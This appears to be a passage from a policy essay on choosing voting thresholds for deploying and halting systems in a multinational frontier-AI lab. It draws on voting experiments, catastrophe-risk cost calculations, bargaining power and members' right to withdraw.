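With a threshold of five, the state would be on the losing side 36 per cent of the time in every row. So some doubt about its lead moves it only part of the way towards the threshold that a member with no idea of its position would choose. Doubt about what future systems will do also moves a state in that direction. A state that is certain of its lead but expects to favour only six deployments in ten prefers a threshold of four. That expectation may be realistic, because the country with the most advanced economy also has the most for hackers to attack.

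Countries' relative power does change over time. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* describes how the Western powers that founded most international organisations are losing weighted votes and finding it harder to assemble majorities, while China and India gain influence. But a treaty has to last long enough for such shifts to matter. Forethought's draft would lapse within five years of AGI, so a country with a comfortable lead could reasonably expect to keep it throughout. The members could instead agree on thresholds that apply only to systems trained some years after signing, when their positions are harder to predict. They would still need a rule for systems trained before then, and they would know much more about who stood to gain from that rule when they bargained over it.

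### How people choose thresholds in experiments

Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, divided 85 people into 17 groups of five. In each of nine rounds, a group first decided how many votes it would need to choose a point on a grid, then had to agree on one. Each member had a favourite point and lost money in proportion to its distance from the group's choice. This loss represented external cost. The group also paid a fee for each vote the proposer called in, and this fee represented decision cost. Members knew the penalty and the fee when they chose the threshold, but not where their favourite points would be. The table shows the average threshold they voted for.

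| Penalty per unit of distance | Fee of $0.50 per vote | Fee of $1 per vote | Fee of $2 per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 2.78 | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| $0.25 | 3.06 | 2.53 | 2.16 |
| $0.50 | 3.66 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

People wanted higher thresholds when votes were cheap and bad outcomes were expensive, as Buchanan and Tullock predicted. When each vote cost $2, however, the penalty for a bad outcome made almost no difference to the threshold people wanted. No group chose unanimity in any of the 153 rounds.

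The experimenters fixed both costs in dollars, whereas states would have to estimate them and might disagree. They also excluded postponement, because a group that failed three votes or ran out of its two minutes earned nothing. This makes a high threshold look worse than it would for a deployment, where a failed vote leaves the members without the system but free to try again. The participants also couldn't lose money overall, so they had no disaster to protect themselves against. The result shows that people respond sensibly to costs they can see, but it is little evidence of whether governments that fear a catastrophe would give up their vetoes.

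Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, left decision costs out and varied how much people stood to gain or lose. They showed 130 participants in Nuremberg 21 sets of possible gains and losses from a proposal. For each set, the participants chose how many of five votes the proposal should need, before learning how it would affect them. With L as the average loss of those who lose and G as the average gain of those who gain, the best threshold for a group of N is

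N × L / (L + G),

rounded up to a whole number. This gives the same answers as the earlier formula for raising the threshold one vote at a time. If losers lose €5 and winners gain €2, the result is 3.57, so the proposal should need four votes.

Participants adjusted their thresholds in the right direction, but too little. When one vote was best they chose 2.3 on average, and when five were best they chose 3.9. An early draft, *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* (Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues, 2017), concluded that people give too little protection to minorities with a lot at stake. The 2020 analysis of the same data does not support this. Participants gave the right minority too much protection about as often as too little. The averages drifted towards the middle largely because some people protected the wrong side, for example by requiring four or five votes for a proposal whose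 supporters would gain far more than its opponents would lose. A later version of *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms* (Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues, 2023) also found no significant bias in either direction.

If the groups had used the thresholds that participants chose, and everyone had voted in their own interest, they would have obtained 63 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 59 per cent if they had used simple majority every time. Only 16 per cent of choices protected the wrong side, but these caused 59 per cent of the loss. For a lab, this suggests that requiring six votes where seven would be best is a fairly small mistake, and that making a dangerous system easy to deploy and hard to halt would be a much larger one.

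Participants also made an error that negotiators could easily repeat. In some cases the gain and the loss were both €2.50, so the best threshold was three votes regardless of how likely each was. But participants chose an average threshold of 2.4 votes when gains were twice as likely as losses, and 3.7 when losses were twice as likely. They overlooked that a proposal that harms more people already gets fewer votes. A government that wants a low deployment threshold because most systems will be safe is making the same mistake, except that frequent agreement does reduce bargaining costs.

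Both experiments kept people ignorant of their own interests. Hoffmann and Renes found that when people know their interests, their preferences between rules depend on what they personally expect to earn, which can prevent a group from adopting an efficient rule. In their published paper, *Flip a coin or vote?* (2021), they add that this resistance weakens when the less efficient alternative is risky. A state might therefore accept an unfavourable threshold if it thought the alternative to a joint lab was a dangerous race. Grüner and colleagues also cite earlier work by two of them in which some people chose rules against their own interests out of concern for the group's total gain.

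### When the total has no single lowest point

The calculation may not recommend a single threshold even when members agree on both decision costs and external costs. Suppose that two of the nine states will always vote together, and that any member might be in the pair. External cost then falls sharply when the threshold reaches eight votes, because the pair can block any decision. The figures below are invented.

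| Votes needed | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 5 | 33 |
| 6 | 27 | 9 | 36 |
| 7 | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| 8 | 8 | 25 | 33 |
| 9 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Thresholds of five and eight votes have the same total cost, and negotiators who compromised on six or seven would pick something worse than either. A member that raised the threshold one vote at a time until the total stopped falling would settle on five, even if eight had a slightly lower total. Because the two totals are equal, a change of 1 in anyone's estimate moves the recommended threshold by three votes.

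*The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* describes an extreme case in which the total cost is the same at every threshold, because the effort of persuading each additional member exactly offsets the harm that its consent prevents. The group must then choose on other grounds, such as a moral standard, the purpose of the organisation or a second round of bargaining. A lab could ask which mistake would be easier to correct, which would favour requiring eight votes to release a model's weights and five to start a trial in a few hospitals.

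A hesitant government may find it easier to join seven others than to go first. If this makes later votes easier to secure, and external cost stays high until nearly everyone has to agree, the best threshold is at one of the two extremes, and members have to compare only those. In the paper's version, the lower extreme means giving up collective decisions, which for the lab would mean separate national programmes.

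### When one loss is catastrophic

Some of the losses that members fear from frontier AI are large enough to outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose each state that wants a deployment loses 10 if it doesn't happen. The states that oppose it think it adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which each member would lose K, so their expected loss is 0.03 × K each. Leaving bargaining costs aside, a lab with nine member states should require all nine votes if that expected loss is more than eight times the loss from a missed deployment, which means K is above about 2,700. Bargaining costs raise this figure, but however high they are, a large enough catastrophe would still justify requiring all nine votes.

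On these terms, the calculation recommends unanimity for almost any powerful system, however useful. But it includes only the risk of catastrophe from deploying the system. Supporters may think that going without the system is dangerous too, perhaps because it could detect attacks that a rival's AI makes possible. If they believe that a failed vote adds 1 percentage point to the chance of the same catastrophe, the cost of inaction for each of them is 10 + 0.01 × K.

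| Size of the catastrophe (K) | Best threshold if only deploying can cause it | Best threshold if not deploying can also cause it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 7 |

However large K becomes, the opponents' loss never reaches more than three times the supporters' loss, so the best threshold stays at seven. The same reasoning applies to a halt. If members count only the danger of leaving a system on, any one of them should be able to switch it off. If switching it off also carries a third as much danger, a halt should need three votes. (Someone who regards extinction as infinitely bad cannot use this method at all, because both expected losses are then infinite. They can still compare the two probabilities.)

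The best threshold now depends on two small probabilities that nobody can measure well. If the risk each side fears is 2 percentage points, the best threshold is five. If the risk opponents fear is 3 points and the risk supporters fear is only 0.1, the best threshold is nine for any sufficiently large catastrophe. States that wanted quick deployments would also have an incentive to exaggerate the threat from rivals, and states that wanted a veto would have an incentive to exaggerate the danger from the lab.

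Buchanan and Tullock think a member that fears very severe losses may prefer to put up with whatever others do privately if it cannot get something close to a veto. That is reasonable for a landowner whose neighbours can do him only limited harm, but a state outside the lab still faces the risk of a catastrophe from somebody else's AI. The greater that risk, the more thresholds the state should be willing to accept.

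### Bargaining power and the right to leave

The less a state would lose by staying out, the more it can also demand. In the earlier illustrative calculation for a harmful deployment, the total cost to a member was 29.5 with a threshold of six, 27.4 with seven, 34.3 with eight and 123.9 with nine. A state with no AI industry that expected to lose 120 outside the lab would join at any threshold up to eight. One with a strong industry that expected to lose 30 would join only at six or seven. If it expected to lose only 25, it would find no threshold acceptable and would want something extra, such as more votes than the others or a permanent veto.

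Posner and Sykes argue, according to Forethought's summary, that the choice of voting rule also depends on how unequally states gain and lose from decisions and on how much weight they give to the future. They expect lower thresholds to be acceptable to similar states and to patient states, which tend to be rich. Patient states presumably accept lower thresholds because they can tolerate losing a vote now if they expect to win others later. By this reasoning, nine wealthy democracies should settle on a lower threshold than a lab that also included poorer countries. Frontier AI may weaken this prediction, because a rich country that thinks the next two years will decide who leads has little reason to be patient.

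Posner and Sykes find every major voting system unsatisfactory, but they blame the difficulty of designing a good one more than the selfishness of great powers. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number bought, so that three votes cost nine times as much as one. States that care more about a decision would buy more votes. In the earlier example of a medical system worth 4 to each of eight states, a ninth state would be outvoted if it stood to lose 10 but would win if it stood to lose 40. Members would not have to guess how much they would gain or lose when they signed the treaty. However, rich states could afford more votes, and Posner and Sykes concede that the method may be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon.

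Power plays a larger role in the history that Forethought surveys. The United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted voting in 1994. Powerful countries accepted one vote each in the United Nations General Assembly, where they expected to lose often, but made sure its resolutions would not be binding. For the Security Council, the permanent members insisted on vetoes and smaller countries on a high supermajority, which is now nine of fifteen votes. When some members of the world's main trade agreement resisted new commitments in the 1990s, the largest trading powers left it and founded the World Trade Organization. The others had to follow or lose access to the markets of those powers.

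A leading AI state could use the same tactics. It could refuse to join without a veto, accept a low threshold for decisions that did not bind it, or leave and invite the others to a new lab on its own terms. *Optimal voting rules for international organizations* (2022) starts from the fact that no outside authority enforces agreements between countries, so any voting rule must be one they prefer to keep. A threshold that suited everyone at signing may no longer do so after the balance of power shifts, and it can then be hard to change. At the International Monetary Fund, the high threshold for amendments lets the United States block them alone, and it is holding up a reform of the members' shares.

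The Loop suggests that special veto rights could keep the most important states in an organisation. It also reports that giving members a formal right to leave does not make them more likely to leave. Western powers accepted equal votes in the original trade agreement partly because they could easily withdraw.

A right to leave an AI lab makes halts less effective. If a state that loses a vote can leave with a copy of the system, it can keep running it, and the halt protects nobody from what that state does with it. The treaty could let members withdraw from future projects but require existing systems to stay under the lab's control. A state with a strong industry of its own would give up the most under this clause and would probably ask for a higher halting threshold in return.
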